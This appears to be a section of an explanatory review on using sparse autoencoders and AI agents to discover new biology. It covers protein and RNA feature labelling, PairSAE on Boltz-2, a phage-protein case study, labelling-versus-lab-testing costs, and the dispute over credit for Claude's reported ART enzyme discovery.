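The *RumiFold* rule can only label a feature with a concept that Swiss-Prot already contains. The features it leaves unlabelled may be noise, but some may respond to biology that nobody has recorded. Finding such biology is one of the main hopes for SAEs in science, and it requires other kinds of evidence because no database contains the right answer.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

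*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are good at finding concepts even if they are a poor tool for working with concepts the user already knows. The paper responds to two large comparisons in which SAEs performed worse than simpler methods, after which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

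In both comparisons, the user names the concept at the start. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features of Gemma 2 9B did no better than classifiers trained on the model's internal state, even when examples were scarce or some were mislabelled. In Wu and colleagues' AxBench, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than amplifying a feature for it. Peng and colleagues find neither result surprising. An SAE computes its features from the internal state, so the features cannot contain information that the state lacks, and they usually lose some. Prompting works well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

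Suppose an editor wants to know what makes people click on headlines. A classifier trained on a model's internal state may predict clicks well, but its weights don't explain why people click. An SAE turns the same information into a finite list of possible reasons. The editor trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has an explainer label only those features. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". In earlier work, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so replication by another group would strengthen the evidence.

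A flawed feature does less harm here than in detection or steering. Once the hypothesis is in words, a person or a language model can mark which headlines express surprise and compare their clicks with those of other headlines, without using the SAE. If the feature missed half of the surprising headlines, the comparison still includes them. If the label was wrong, the link with clicks will probably disappear.

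Peng and colleagues also cite work on how language models produce their answers. When a model computed 36 + 59, the active features included one for a units digit of 5 and one for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, which together give 95. Few people would have thought to test for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50", so a method that requires the user to name the concept would have missed it.

However, Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a limited sense. A concept is unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everybody knows what surprise is, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks. In biology, people often hope for more than this:

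| Finding | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar concept predicts an outcome | Headlines that express surprise get more clicks | Marking headlines for surprise and comparing their clicks |
| A familiar concept applies where no annotation mentions it | A protein has a known fold that its database entry omits | Determining the protein's structure |
| A pattern has no existing description | A feature marks residues that share a role no biologist has identified | An experiment that shows what the residues do, and a search for earlier descriptions |

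The headline and arithmetic results support using SAEs to choose among concepts that people already understand, but they provide little evidence about patterns that nobody has described. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still see no reason for more SAE research if they think the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts.

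### What an explainer cannot name

An explainer can describe a feature only in concepts it already has. A language model learned its biology from published work, so if a feature responds to something that biology has no term for, the model will probably choose the closest familiar term. The feature then looks explained, and anyone searching the dictionary for unexplained features will skip it.

In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on six layers of RiNALMo, a 650-million-parameter language model for RNA. RNA is a single-stranded relative of DNA that folds back on itself, forming paired stretches called stems and unpaired loops. For each feature, they gave GPT-5 counts of the letters the feature was active on, example stretches with their structural class, and a list of known RNA motifs. GPT-5 then wrote a short label and gave a reason for it.

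All 15 example labels that Kim and Nam print describe a run or an excess of certain letters, such as G or A, and 13 add a structural class, as in "Poly-G" in stems. These are the categories in GPT-5's prompt. If a feature marked a particular protein's binding site, and that site happened to be a stem rich in G, GPT-5 would probably have written the same label, because its input contained nothing about binding.

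Some of the labels may not describe what makes a feature selective. Feature 219 is labelled "Poly-U" in stems because about 50% of the positions where it is active are in stems. But about half of all positions in many folded RNAs are in stems, so the structural part of this label may add nothing. Kim and Nam say that the most reliable interpretations come from comparison with known annotations, and they present the method as exploratory, not as a validated way to discover biology. They do prompt GPT-5 to note consistent patterns that match no known motif, so that people can follow them up.

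The objection is weaker when familiar words can be combined into a new description. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria. An explainer with no concept of CRISPR could still have written "short repeats at regular intervals". That label would have been correct and useful, although it would not have revealed what the repeats do. Features that depend on something missing from the explainer's input are harder to label, and a larger vocabulary would not help with them.

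### Testing a feature before it has a name

Researchers can test a feature before naming or describing it by comparing its activations with a structure or a measurement. For example, they can test whether it marks the same three-dimensional shape in unrelated proteins, or whether it predicts how tightly a drug binds, and neither test depends on an explainer's vocabulary.

*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) provides an example from Boltz-2, a co-folding model, which predicts how a protein and other molecules fit together. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a small molecule, or ligand, binds. Ordinary SAEs are hard to apply to co-folding models because these models store information about pairs of tokens. For a complex of 500 tokens, Boltz-2 has 500 lists of numbers for the individual tokens and 250,000 for the pairs, so applying an SAE to every pair would produce far too many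 activations to study.

PairSAE first summarises the pair table, using a standard method of compression, into a short description of each token's role in its row and column. It adds this to the token's own state and computes one set of features, $h_i$, for token *i*. The same features then have to reconstruct both the token's state $s_i$ and the pair entries $z_{ij}$:

$$\hat{s}_i = D^{s} h_i + b^{s}$$

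$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b^{z}$$

The second formula keeps the number of features manageable but limits what they can represent. It adds a contribution from each token, with no term for the combination. Suppose residue A is bonded to A′ and B to B′, and one number in the pair table is 1 for bonded pairs and 0 for all others. The true values for A–A′ and B–B′ add to 2, while those for A–B′ and B–A′ add to 0. The formula always makes these two sums equal, so it cannot reproduce the table. A PairSAE feature can record that a residue forms a bond, but the reconstruction cannot fully record which partner it bonds with.

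Migliorini and colleagues trained PairSAEs on two layers of Boltz-2 and compared the features with UniProt annotations. When they used the adjusted recall from InterPLM, which they counted per complex, 50–53% of the concepts had a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5. With recall per token, 24–29% did. For neurons in the last layer of a mid-sized ESM-2 model, the shares were 20% with adjusted recall and 0.8% with recall per token. This comparison changes both the model and the unit, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from PairSAE.

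They then looked for features that predict binding strength, using the method Peng and colleagues describe for headlines. For each of 980 complexes, they took the highest activation of every feature and fitted a linear model with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. With 291 of the 16,384 features, the model explained 53% of the variance on a separate set of complexes. Feature 2299, which is active on ligands, was the last one left when they raised the penalty. Complexes that activate it have clearly higher predicted binding strength than the rest.

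Feature 2299 has no name because databases contain few annotations for parts of ligands. Migliorini and colleagues call this a key limitation, but feature 2299 also shows that a feature can yield a testable hypothesis before anyone labels it. So far the hypothesis is only about Boltz-2, because the binding strengths are the model's own predictions. Ligand size could also explain the pattern, since larger ligands often bind more tightly and the highest activation over many atoms tends to be greater than over a few. Comparing ligands of equal size would show whether the feature tracks more than size, and measured binding strengths would show whether the pattern holds outside the model.

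### Missing annotations in protein databases

The closest thing to a large test of discovery with protein features is *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, the follow-up to InterPLM by Silberg, Simon and Zou. Their pipeline combines database matching, structural comparison and language-model descriptions. It proposed at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. In these cases, a protein had a recognisable structural pattern but no corresponding CATH entry. Researchers could estimate how many of the proposals are right by hiding some existing annotations and counting how often the pipeline restores them.

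Silberg and colleagues also applied the features to metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA in environmental samples such as soil or water, often from organisms nobody has grown in a laboratory. Of 10,240 features, 615 marked consistently similar structures in unannotated metagenomic proteins. The researchers used these features to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to characterised ones. The search takes the same time whatever the size of the database, and each match comes with information about the feature used to find it.

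The 615 features are only 6% of the dictionary, but the rest may also be meaningful. A feature for a flexible region or a chemical pattern without a fixed shape would fail a structural test even if it were perfectly consistent. Conversely, a structural match only suggests a shared function, since enzymes with the same fold can catalyse different reactions.

These results fill gaps in databases. Supplying a missing CATH annotation assigns a known topology to another protein, and a metagenomic match relates an unfamiliar protein to a familiar one. Both are useful, but neither adds a concept to biology. Silberg and colleagues come closer, reporting that some features mark parts of domains that databases don't list separately. But SAEs can split a pattern without a corresponding division in nature, so calling such a part a new concept would require showing that it has its own function or evolutionary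 history.

### Unknown proteins that turned out not to be new

*Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* shows how easily a gap in a database can look like a discovery. Lindsey and co-authors from Goodfire and Tufts University studied about 600 phage proteins with no known function. They used ESM-2's internal states without an SAE, but the same problem arises with SAE features.

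A classifier trained on the model's states could sort known phage proteins into broad functions with 60% accuracy even when a protein had no detectable relative, compared with about 16% for standard lookup methods. It assigned a function with high confidence to 61 of the 600 unknown proteins. About 90 others seemed promising because their states lay far from those of any protein with a known function, and they formed small clusters, as new protein families might.

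The researchers then searched the full set of known proteins for similar sequences. They found a near-identical match for 94% of the 600 and no relative for only 32. Seven of those 32 were among the 90 or so that the model had labelled unusual. About five would be expected by chance, so the model's labels were almost no help in identifying new sequences.

Finally, the researchers predicted structures for the 32 proteins. Six resembled known folds, four were too short to form a domain, and 22 gave weak or uncertain structures. None qualified as a new fold. The results for the 22 are less conclusive than those for the other ten, because structure prediction tends to work less well for proteins without relatives. Lindsey interprets the 22 proteins as probably disordered.

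For 82% of the proteins with a near-identical match, however, the match was itself "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical", so it did not reveal the protein's function. Only about 10% of the matches supplied a specific function that the phage database lacked. One protein, for example, was identical to FlhD, a well-studied *E. coli* protein that helps control the bacterium's swimming apparatus. The phage database had missed it because it does not cover bacterial genes.

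Treating a feature that matches no Swiss-Prot concept as new requires at least searching other databases and comparing structures first. These checks take less work than an experiment, and in the phage study they removed every candidate for a new protein family.

### Ten million features and the cost of testing them

Few of the features extracted from protein models have descriptions. Biohub has published two SAEs for every layer of its largest ESMC model, one with 16,384 features and another, for the MLP output, with 131,072. Layer 60 is three quarters of the way through the model, so the model has 80 layers. The smaller SAEs therefore contain about 1.3 million features in total, and the larger ones about 10.5 million. The only SAE with published descriptions contains 0.14% of these features.

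The total probably counts many concepts more than once, since neighbouring layers are likely to represent many of the same things. For layer 60 alone, Biohub offers 30 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, which together have about 1.5 million features describing the same internal states. But one layer may not be enough. In the larger ESM-2 model that Lindsey studied, the functions of phage proteins were easiest to distinguish in a middle layer, with a macro-F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.62 in the last layer.

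Prices reported for labelling text features give a rough idea of what it would cost to describe everything:

| Method | Price per feature | 1.3 million features | 10.5 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass label (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.0002–0.0004 | $260–570 | $2,100–4,600 |
| One-pass label with a detection test (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.006 | $8,300 | $66,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $7,900 | $63,000 |
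| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39–1.70 | $0.5–2.2 million | $4.1–17.8 million |

Protein features would probably cost more to label and score, since the explainer needs database records and structures as well as sequences. Even at ten times the price, all 1.3 million features would cost less than $100,000.

Laboratory testing is the main constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to 15 targets, and that two outside firms made and tested them. Depending on the setup, 22–35% of the designs worked. The article describes this physical testing as the part that still takes weeks, whatever the software. These tests only had to show whether a protein attaches to a given target, whereas researchers testing an unnamed feature would first have to work out what to measure.

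Testing each of the 1.3 million features once would cost $131 million at $100 per test, an assumed price that is probably low for an unfamiliar function. That is about 60 times the highest estimate for labelling them, so the money is better spent on narrowing the list. Suppose that 1,000 of the features represent something new, and that a cheap filter catches 900 of them but also passes 1% of the rest. The laboratory would receive about 14,000 candidates, of which only about one in 16 would represent something new.

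Using the most expensive agent on only those 14,000 candidates, rather than the whole dictionary, would cost between $5,500 and $24,000. If it removed nine tenths of the false leads and kept the real ones, it would save about 11,800 tests, or $1.2 million at the assumed price. These numbers are invented, but across a wide range of prices, careful labelling just before a laboratory test saves more money than it costs.

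### Searching the data without a dictionary

Researchers can also look for new biology in the sequences themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system this way. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the work. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses.

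*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents that were given one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. They worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

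An agent found the system during a side investigation, while reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It noted a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Each repeat is about 200 letters long, and 3 to 21 of them occur in a row beside the enzyme and a partner gene in very large phages. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

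Laboratory work showed that the repeats produce separate short RNAs. In published data from one infection, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA after 15 minutes. As Constantin notes, the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage.

The search used 215.6 million tokens. At InterpAgent's rate of 17,000 tokens per feature, that would label about 12,700 features, fewer than one of ESMC's smaller dictionaries contains. Reading the data directly, without an SAE or any labels, produced 19 candidates that biologists could check in the sequence. The search found repeats even though its instruction did not mention them, whereas automated pipelines and concept-first search find only what someone has specified.

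The comparison favours direct reading, however, because repeats are visible in a string of letters. Some protein features mark residues that are far apart in the sequence and touch only in the folded protein, which an agent would have much more trouble noticing. Agents also cannot read billions of sequences one by one, whereas researchers can use a feature to search them all once they have computed its activations. They could combine the two methods by using a feature to select unusual regions for agents to examine.

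In the ART study, the agent made its find by reading, and interpretability helped explain it only afterwards. Yoon and colleagues traced the moment of recognition to internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

### The dispute over who found it first

Soon after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. It also reports that Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said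 many researchers know about these systems.

Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the team's conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and cannot prove that it did. Outsiders cannot settle the question either, because they cannot compare the published work with Mestre's drafts.

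Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

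Other critics accept the pattern but question whether finding it is a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, cites a biologist who argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR at MIT and the Broad Institute, was more positive and said the finding deserved further investigation.

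The same questions would apply to features. An agent can check a feature against every database and published paper and still miss what other laboratories know but have not published. A feature that marks a consistent pattern is at the same stage as ART. The structure may well be real, but nobody has established what it does.

Direct search has gone further in at least one case, where the work established what the discovered systems can do. MIT reports that its researchers and colleagues at the Broad Institute searched natural diversity and found TIGR, a group of systems that use RNA to find specific sites on DNA. Scientists can reprogram these systems to target any DNA sequence. The work appeared in *Science* in February 2025.

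None of the feature studies reports a comparable result, in which a feature suggested something new and a laboratory then confirmed it. Silberg and colleagues' three checks are all computational, Migliorini and colleagues explain another model's predictions, and Kim and Nam leave stricter tests to future work. A confirmed case may exist elsewhere. The 491 proposed CATH annotations would be a practical place to start, since a laboratory could determine the structures of a random sample of the proteins. Success would confirm known folds in new places, but not a new concept.
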